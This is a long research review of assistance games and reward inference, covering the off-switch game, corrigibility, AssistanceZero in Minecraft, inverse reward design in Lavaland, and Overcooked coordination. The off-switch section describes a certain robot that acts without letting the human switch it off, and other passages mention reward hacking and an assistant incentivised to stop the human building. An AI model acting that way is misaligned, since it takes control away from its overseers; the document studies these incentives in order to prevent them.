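The coordinator's problem also grows exponentially with the number of things the human might want, $|\Theta|$. At each step, the coordinator has to choose the robot's action and a rule giving the human's action for each possibility. If she has $|A^H|$ actions, there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. In a cooking game where each player can prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing, the coordinator has 27 options per step when there are two possible recipes and 2,187 when there are six.

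*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to plan without listing every rule the human might follow. Planning methods for such problems work backwards from the end of the game, so when the planner considers a given step, it has already worked out how the robot would respond later to each possible human action. Since the human knows what she wants, the planner can calculate her best action for each recipe directly and discard every other rule. It then only has to choose among the robot's three possible actions at each step, however many recipes there are.

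With three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds. The new method still finds an optimal solution, and it also works for a human who makes mistakes, including a noisily rational one, as long as her chance of taking each action depends on how good the action is.

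Malik and colleagues could solve larger games, which let them see what optimal teaching looks like. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and she can't tell the robot which. The robot starts by preparing meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Under ordinary IRL, she picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. She often starts with bread or meat, which both recipes use, so the robot can't tell which meal she wants. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

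Teaching also made up for mistakes. In a game with four recipes, a simulated human who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even when her choices were noisy. One who acted as if she were alone succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if her choices were noisy. However, the simulated teacher used signals that the planner had computed for her. Real cooks might well see a partner standing idle and conclude that the partner is waiting for them. In a small pilot with people, which they call very preliminary, Malik and colleagues saw some signs that people teach a robot partner and that a robot trained on the assistance game makes better use of that teaching.

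### When the robot is too sure to correct

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot that takes people literally can be impossible to correct. Suppose a human and a robot are taking turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 1/4.

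She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would always do that, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time, so the odds of the first shape double and its probability rises to 0.4. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong one. If she had placed her own block on top, the probability of the second shape would have risen to 1. She therefore can't get the shape she wants, and the same is true whenever the first shape's initial probability is below 1/3. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

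A robot that expects the person to teach it infers that a block at the side must mean she wants the first shape, because if she had wanted the second, she would have made the move that only fits the second. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play in every game where the human can signal each goal with a different action without losing reward. In such games, the calculation takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

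They also offer this as an answer to the worry that expecting teaching is fragile. They argue that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The block example only partly supports this, because she gains control only if she knows the signals. If she isn't teaching and wants the second shape, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the first. If the starting belief of 1/4 in the first shape is accurate, a robot that expects teaching builds the right shape 62.5% of the time for people who aren't teaching, while the literal robot, which always builds the second shape, is right 75% of the time. For people who do teach, the robot that expects it is always right.

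*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8, because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. A robot that is unsure what she wants therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, provided that she chooses well. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks she might choose wrongly, it does better by acting without her. Sometimes people would want that, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is certain and mistaken would ignore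 an adult in the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

### Two objections from DeepMind

DeepMind's 2018 agenda credits assistance games with the idea of an agent that works towards a reward it can't see, and then makes two objections. The first is that someone still has to choose the distribution from which $\theta$ comes. Instead of writing down one reward function, the designer has to specify how likely every possible reward function is, and the robot's performance depends on how good those probabilities are. If the distribution rules out what the person really wants, the robot can't learn it, however much the person teaches.

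The other objection concerns the human's side of the game. Designers can't tell users how to behave, so they can't achieve the optimal pair of policies. The game also assumes, oddly, that the human sees her own reward. If she could, the most efficient strategy might be to transmit it to the robot at the start, and then she might as well have written it down as an ordinary reward function. The problem exists because people don't have that kind of access to what they want.

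Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had partly anticipated this. The human in their off-switch model acts roughly in line with what she wants but can't write it down correctly, just as people can recognize a good meal without being able to specify one. Malik and colleagues build the same limit into their kitchen task, where the human has no way to name the recipe. This explains why she doesn't just tell the machine $\theta$, but not how she can calculate the best way to signal it.

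In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the person knows her own reward. She chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and learns what she likes by playing. The robot sees which machines she picks but not what they pay. The paper gives conditions under which the robot can still help, and shows that a person who does better alone doesn't always do better with help. The robot's ability to help depends on whether her choices reveal what she has just experienced, so someone who repeats whatever paid off last time may do poorly alone and still be easy to assist.

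Another response is to make the robot responsible for drawing out information about the person's goal. In the maze game in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot chooses which doors to unlock before the person sets out for a target that only she knows. She then takes the best route she can. By changing the layout between rounds, the robot learns more about her target than it could by repeatedly watching her in the same maze. She doesn't have to teach the robot, but it still needs a reasonable model of how she chooses her routes.

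### A house in Minecraft

Until recently, an equally serious practical objection was that nobody had solved a large assistance game. Earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. It takes place in a version of the building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Both players gain a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

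Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of how people build, then train the assistant to be the best partner for that model, rather than looking for an optimal pair of policies. This way, nobody has to tell the user what to do.

The first experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, the assistant has no information about the house, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. As a result, the assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing. When it was rewarded only for its own blocks, with a further incentive to place correct ones, it built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may have a reason to stop the human from building.

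Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move and whether it is good. In an assistance game, the result depends on what the human does next, and its worth depends on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains one neural network to produce four things:

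- which action to take
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which block belongs in each position of the finished house
- what the human will do next

The search uses the last two to estimate what it can't observe. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

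The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Models that only maximized reward, including one that was roughly noisily rational, finished almost the entire house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. These models also predicted people's next actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. A behavior cloning model, trained to copy recordings of five people, predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best model used the cloned behavior to guide a search for reward, and it stayed close to both the actions and the pace of real players.

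Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
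| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The result also held with real people, which the earlier experiments had not shown. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

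Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and they sketch how a chatbot version might work. They didn't test their assistant against RLHF because they decided that RLHF didn't suit the game they used. People would have to judge single actions, and more than half of those are only movement.

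DeepMind's objection about the choice of distribution also still applies, though less strongly. Nobody had to write down the probabilities of $10^{400}$ houses, because the assistant learned what houses look like from a collection that people had built. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection, so the study gives little evidence about how it would help a player who wants to build something other than a house.

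### What an efficient learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in practice but has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first guarantee for learning algorithms that run in reasonable time. In its version of the game, the players meet over many rounds. In each round the human has a new preference and takes one action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward they earned. The guarantee compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

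Finding that pair by brute force is infeasible because ten possible preferences and five actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the response it will get, and she picks the item that suits her best. The more items the menu has, the less another one adds. For problems with such diminishing returns, approximate methods can guarantee $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

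The two players also have to arrive at the menu without a coordinator. The human's algorithm plans the whole menu but changes it rarely, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly after each change. Over time, their average reward reaches at least 63% of the best pair's. Ignoring some slowly growing factors, halving the remaining shortfall from that level takes 16 times as many rounds. It takes only 4 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code for the human to announce a new menu. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

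The guarantee is for the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a real assistant would lose a third of the value. It requires the human to follow her algorithm too, which DeepMind said designers couldn't ask of users. Each round ends after one action from each player, so the theory doesn't yet cover a long task with a single fixed goal, such as cooking a meal or building a house.

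## Can an agent work out what its instructions left out?

Most designers write a reward function, watch what the robot does, and edit the function until the behavior looks right, rather than teaching the robot by demonstration or by playing a game with it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider what a robot should conclude from the finished function. In their example, Alice builds a robot that she expects to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function still assigns lava a number, but the number is arbitrary, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

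Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the reward Alice wrote as a choice she made with her training environments in mind. Those environments contained no lava, so the robot can't tell whether she would want a penalty for it. They compare this to how people understand each other. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

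### From the written reward to the intended one

*Inverse reward design* assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior she likes in the training environment. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the reward Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the list she has in mind, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. $\phi(\tau)$ is how much of each feature, such as grass, the path $\tau$ contains. The expectation is the average true reward the robot earns in training when it follows the written reward. This is the noisily rational formula again, with reward functions as the options, and $\beta$ now measures how good Alice is at designing them.

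Suppose the training yard has a dirt path and a shortcut across the grass. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 2 to her and the shortcut 1, and if she likes grass, the values are swapped. She may also dislike lava or not care about it. That makes four possible goals, all equally likely at first, and she could write down any of them as the reward function. She writes one that sends the robot along the dirt path. With $\beta = 1$, the robot's probability that she dislikes grass rises from 50% to 73%, and with $\beta = 5$ it rises to 99.3%. The probability that she dislikes lava stays at 50% in both cases, as it should, because the yard has no lava and her opinion of it doesn't affect what she would write.

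The symbol $\propto$ leaves out the difficult part of the calculation. To get a probability from the right-hand side, the robot has to divide it by the sum of the same expression over every reward function Alice could have written. The robot can't skip this division, because the sum is different for each candidate goal. A goal that gives a high reward to everything would make Alice's choice look excellent, but it would make all her other options look excellent too, and the division corrects for this. In the yard, the sum has four terms. In general, the weights can take any value, so the sum has infinitely many terms, and for each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved with that reward function.

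Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of reward functions. The second follows maximum-entropy IRL and sums over paths instead of reward functions. With the second, the robot in effect computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behavior as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them. The better the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

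### Planning for the worst case

If the robot chooses the path with the highest average reward across its range of possible rewards, its uncertainty has no effect, because this is the same as planning with the average weights. Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, the route over dirt takes 8 steps, and a shortcut across one lava cell takes 5. If the robot's samples for the value of lava are −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0 and the robot takes the shortcut.

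Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of its sampled rewards. The robot could now lose as much as 15 in reward by taking the shortcut, so it goes the long way round. In a preliminary comparison, picking the worst sample separately at each step was much safer than picking it once for the whole path. They suspect this is because the robot has a limited number of samples, and a sample picked for the whole path has to give every kind of terrain a low reward at once, while one picked for a single step only has to do so for one kind.

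Worst-case planning also needs a reference point to compare each reward with. Without one, the robot's choice can depend on how the designer happened to measure the features. If one option scores zero on all of them, its reward is 0 under every sample, and a cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under every sample. A robot that uses its starting position as the reference point tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Comparing with the typical terrain of the training environment worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to how similar their training and test maps were, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

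### Lavaland

They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Why the written reward fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Training never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree during training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
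| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, which vary with the terrain | The reward was fitted to samples of safe terrain only |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier has no category for lava |

The last two are more realistic because the robot has no lava detector. It has to notice that its 50 numbers are unlike any it saw in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared it with that of a robot that took the written reward literally. In the first two conditions, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava. In the reward-hacking condition, it considered it just as likely that Alice had meant to reward the other sensor's reading, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized. The results for raw observations were much the same. With the classifier, all the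 robots did far worse. The literal robot did badly whenever the classifier mistook even one lava cell for the target. The robot using inverse reward design struggled because the classifier sits between the raw observations and the reward, which makes it harder to infer how uncertain the reward is. The rates appear in a bar chart without exact figures, on a scale that runs to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the other two.

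No human designer took part. In the first two conditions the researchers drew the written reward at random, and in the others they fixed it at 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The results show that the method works for a designer who forgets lava, but they are little evidence of how it handles the other mistakes real designers make. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the robot sensed terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants, so every reward the robot considered would be wrong.

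The caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer questions.

### Asking the designer

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues worked out what those questions could be. In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalizing price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She stops without noticing that she left out overnight flights, and the next time the assistant buys one because it is cheaper.

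Ordinary inverse reward design doesn't help much here. From Alice's final reward function, the assistant learns only that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, and nothing about overnight flights. The active version has her choose between two reward functions. Both wrongly ignore layovers, but one would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

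The assistant can learn a lot by asking about second-rate options. If Alice picks the best of five reward functions, there are only five possible answers, but a series of questions about two at a time can reveal her full ranking, out of 120 possible rankings. Short questions also take less computation, because the sum in the formula covers only the options in the question. The assistant chooses the question it expects to be most informative, which favors questions whose answer it can't predict but that Alice could answer without guessing. Another kind of question fixes most of the weights and has her adjust one to three of the others.

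Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flights and on *Chilly World*, a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the agent should approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured its performance in 100 new ones. Even when chosen at random, short questions led to better performance than repeated runs of the original method after as few as five questions, though long questions taught the agent more at the start. Choosing informative questions improved the results substantially, and the agent often recovered the true reward completely.

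It could also learn a reward that depended on combinations of features, even when the questions covered only simple weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed the true reward was a simple weighted sum, it became confident and performed badly, much like the learners with wrong models of people in the earlier experiments.

The designer was again a program that chose its answers using the noisily rational formula, and the agent knew the exact value of $\beta$. Mindermann and colleagues assumed that people would answer short questions more accurately than long ones but didn't test this. Their method also can't solve the original problem, because lava was absent from the training environment. The agent could ask about overnight flights because they were on sale during training, but no reward function Alice might choose in an environment without lava would reveal what she thinks of it. The robot would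 have to act cautiously or show her new environments.

### What a room reveals about its owner

The state of a room is also evidence about what Alice forgot to mention, such as the vase. Shah and colleagues use a method called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* to infer a reward from the room as the robot finds it on its first day.

Ordinary IRL would need a record of Alice's movements. Here the robot sees only how they ended, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room it sees. If $s_0$ is the state of the room and $\theta$ is what Alice wants,

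$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where the noisily rational model gives the probability of each history $\tau$.

For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could have walked on the carpet, on the bare floor or over the vase. If she has no preference, each route has a probability of 1/3. The vase survives in 32 of the 243 possible histories, because each trip could have used either of the two safe routes, so the probability of finding it intact is about 13%. If breaking the vase loses her 3 points, that probability rises to about 88%. Finding the vase intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares about it by 6.7, and after ten trips it would multiply them by 45. The carpet looks the same whether or not she walked on it, so the robot learns almost nothing about her preferences regarding carpets.

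To find the best $\theta$, the robot starts with a guess and treats each possible history as a demonstration. It works out how maximum-entropy IRL would adjust the guess for that history and weights the adjustment by how probable the history is. It adds up the weighted adjustments, uses the total to update the guess, and repeats. It carries running totals forward from each time step to the next, so it doesn't need to list every history. It then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice wrote, using a number $\lambda$ to set the balance between them.

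### Six tests against side-effect penalties

Other researchers had tried to prevent this kind of damage by penalizing change, which requires no knowledge of what anyone wants. Shah and colleagues compared their method with two such penalties. The simpler one penalizes any change to the room's features from how the robot found them. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the other, *relative reachability*, in 2018. It penalizes the robot for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

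| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train in the written reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
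| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the vase room, every method except following the written reward alone kept the robot from breaking the vase. The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The penalty for any change led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. Relative reachability avoided this mistake, since a broken train can't run again. Simulating the past also avoided it, because the robot inferred that Alice didn't want the train broken and didn't care where on the track it was.

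The next room has three apple trees and a basket, and the written reward is zero. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The robot inferred from this that she wanted apples in the basket and went to pick more. Neither penalty could lead to this behavior, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

The battery room tests whether a robot can recognize a side effect that people want. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery left and the train running. When the written reward mentioned only the purple door, both penalties treated using up the last battery as damage, so the train stopped. With simulation of the past, the robot put the battery in the train. It also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries behaves almost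 exactly like someone who wants the train to run. The mistake was harmless in this room.

In the last room, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, but directly in the robot's path. The robot knows where she started, so it expects the vase to be intact whether or not she cares about it. The intact vase is therefore no evidence that she does, and the robot walks over it. Both penalties protect this vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

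Surprisingly, the robot spared the far-away vase when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider histories in which she began at the purple door. Her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so she would have had to walk around it to leave it intact. Shah and colleagues see this as a benefit of considering more varied histories. But if Alice did start in the far corner, the robot reached the right conclusion by inferring her preference from a detour she never made.

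The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence. But it gets worse at learning tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps would seem to have little interest in apples.

Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to show what the method can and can't do, so five successes out of six shouldn't be read as a success rate. They also tuned $\lambda$ for every method they compared. The choice of $\lambda$ would matter in a real house, since a reward inferred from the state of a room usually favors leaving it that way and a written task usually requires changing something. They doubt that a robot should act on the tasks it infers, because it might go and pick apples when Alice has asked for something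 else. The method also wouldn't infer that people want things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

### Beyond small grids

Both methods depended on assumptions that rarely hold outside a gridworld. The robot had to know exactly how its actions change the world. Researchers chose most of the features by hand, except for the raw observations in Lavaland, and the true reward was usually a weighted sum of the features. The worlds were also small enough for the robot to solve its planning problem exactly, many times over.

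In 2021, David Lindner and colleagues removed several of these assumptions from the method of simulating the past. According to their summary on AIhub, a website about AI research, reasoning about all possible pasts is infeasible in even moderately large environments. Their version, *Deep RLSP*, trains neural networks to work backwards from a state, estimating what the person did just before it and what the world looked like then. The robot can then simulate plausible pasts without listing every possible one. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

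Researchers tested the method on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one test, they gave it a state in which the Cheetah, a two-legged runner, was balancing on its front leg. Few kinds of behavior end in that position, so it is strong evidence that the Cheetah is trying to balance. The method could learn to reproduce the skill from that single state.

This was much more complex than the grids, but the evidence was of a different kind. The state came from an agent in the middle of performing the skill, so it was closer to one frame of a demonstration than to a room that someone has left. The result shows that a robot can infer a skill from very little information, but it is weaker evidence that a robot could enter an unfamiliar house and infer what not to break. Work on the code seems to have ended quickly. The researchers created the repository in March 2021 and last updated it on 4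 May of that year, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied conflicting rewards. In their example, Alice says she wants a short flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. She can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Her stated preference favors the $9 flight, while her past purchases favor the $1 flight. If a dollar and an hour mattered equally to her, the $2 flight would be best.

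Normally an assistant would multiply the probabilities from the two sources. If either set rests on a wrong model of Alice, every possible reward then looks very unlikely, and the result is probably meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to become less certain instead, keep considering the compromises, and check with Alice before buying. Their method, *multitask inverse reward design*, keeps the reward functions that are compatible with behavior in between what the two rewards would produce. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between caution and being informative enough to act on.

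### Uses since 2021

Few later studies use either idea, and most of those are still on grids. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the method of Mindermann and colleagues, again in a world of cells described by lists of features. *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability* (2021) compares its approach with inverse reward design, but its robot is designed by hand to avoid unfamiliar tiles. The survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still illustrates inverse reward design with the original lava results.

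The broader argument has been developed further than the algorithm. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete description of what a person wants eventually leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. One of his remedies is to keep revising the reward, and he uses inference from written rewards to support this. On this view, a reward function is never finished, and the designer's latest version is evidence about what the next one should be.

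Language model researchers seem to cite inverse reward design only as background. *Learning from Failures* (2025) cites it among methods for learning from imperfect data, and *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in its references. The most similar method is probably the "reverse reward engineering" in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024). This method builds a proxy reward from simple features, starting with answer length, and trains a language model on it. The proxy counts as a success if a separate "ground truth" reward keeps rising along with it. Inverse reward design, by contrast, has to infer the true reward.

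Language models offer another way to fill in what a designer leaves out. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), users described the behavior they wanted or gave a few examples. A language model such as GPT-3 then compared the agent's behavior with this prompt and supplied the reward during training. In all three tasks, the resulting agents fit the users' goals better than agents trained on rewards learned from labeled examples. A model trained on a lot of text about lava may penalize an agent for entering it even if the designer never mentions it. But the agent still treats the resulting reward as final, with no estimate of where it might be wrong.

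*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does keep that uncertainty, treating the true reward as unknown and the proxy as an approximation of it. One example it gives of a proxy is a network fitted to people's choices, as in RLHF. However, it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, whereas inverse reward design gets its information from how the proxy depends on the environments the designer had in mind. Applying inverse reward design to a language model would mean working out how the model would have behaved in training under many alternative rewards. Each could require something close to a new training run, which may be why nobody seems to have tried it.

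## What did the Overcooked experiments show about cooperating with people?

Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and inverse reward design all start with a machine that doesn't know what a person wants. Carroll, Shah and colleagues removed that uncertainty in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In their experiments, a person and an agent cook soup together, and both get 20 points for every soup they serve. The agent trains on that reward, so it doesn't have to infer one, but it does have to learn how its partner behaves.

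The work still belongs to the same program. It came from some of the same Berkeley researchers, and it concerns the model of how people act, which reward inference relies on. Once the reward is known, that model is the main thing left that can go wrong. In assistance-game terms, both players already know $\theta$ but still have to coordinate. If an agent fails with people even then, inferring their goals perfectly wouldn't be enough to make it helpful.

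### Why a good opponent can be a poor partner

Programs had beaten experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against a human in training. They learned by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, or by similar methods. Carroll and colleagues think this worked because those games are competitive, and they use two small game trees to explain why. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human does.

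In the competitive game, the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right, where it gets 3 if the human responds well and 7 if the human makes a mistake. An opponent's mistakes can only help the agent, so it can plan for a perfect opponent and be sure of getting at least 3.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent expects a perfect partner, so it goes left, where the human's best reply is worth 8. The human makes a mistake, and they each get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Planning for a perfect partner makes the highest payoff possible but doesn't guarantee anything close to it.

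Cooperation can fail even if the human makes no mistake, because agents that train together can settle on private signals. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints about their cards, agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A newcomer would have no reason to read the hint that way.

### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can in 400 time steps. To make and deliver a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each of the five kitchens makes coordination difficult in a different way.

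| Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does what, since one cook is closer to the onions and the other to the serving counter |
| Coordination Ring | Which way to go around a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | Passing things over, since one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots |
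| Counter Circuit | Handing onions across a counter, which is faster than carrying them around it |

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing online. After discarding incomplete games and very poor ones, they had 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these randomly in half and used behavior cloning to train a model of a human player on each half. The agent trained with one model and never with the other, which stood in for a human in the tests.

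Because the models had so little data, they used 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion, and a rule that made them move at random if they got stuck. In the first three kitchens, most of the models then scored about as well as an average person. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning with its cloned partner. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, it began with self-play and gradually switched to the cloned partner, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let the partner do all the cooking. Carroll and colleagues compared it with an agent trained by self-play and one trained by *population-based training*. In their version of that method, three agents play with each other, and altered copies of the best one replace the worst.

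Both of these agents did very well with their usual partners, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent that had trained with the human model did far better, and came closer to the score of an agent that had trained with the stand-in itself.

In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tried agents that planned instead of learning. A planner that expected its partner to move optimally did badly with the stand-in, which was much slower than it expected. A planner with an exact model of the stand-in did well. But when the planner used the other cloned model, it couldn't tolerate the model's errors and often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both models came from recordings of the same kind of play. One reason was that the planners and their partners never acted at random, so nothing broke the loop.

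### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three types of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both of the others. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the other two. The researchers attribute its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the poor human models for those kitchens.

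The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it depended partly on which games the researchers counted. They removed 41 games, including many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the lead over population training remained significant. Removing those games makes sense for measuring teamwork, but real users may also test an agent's limits.

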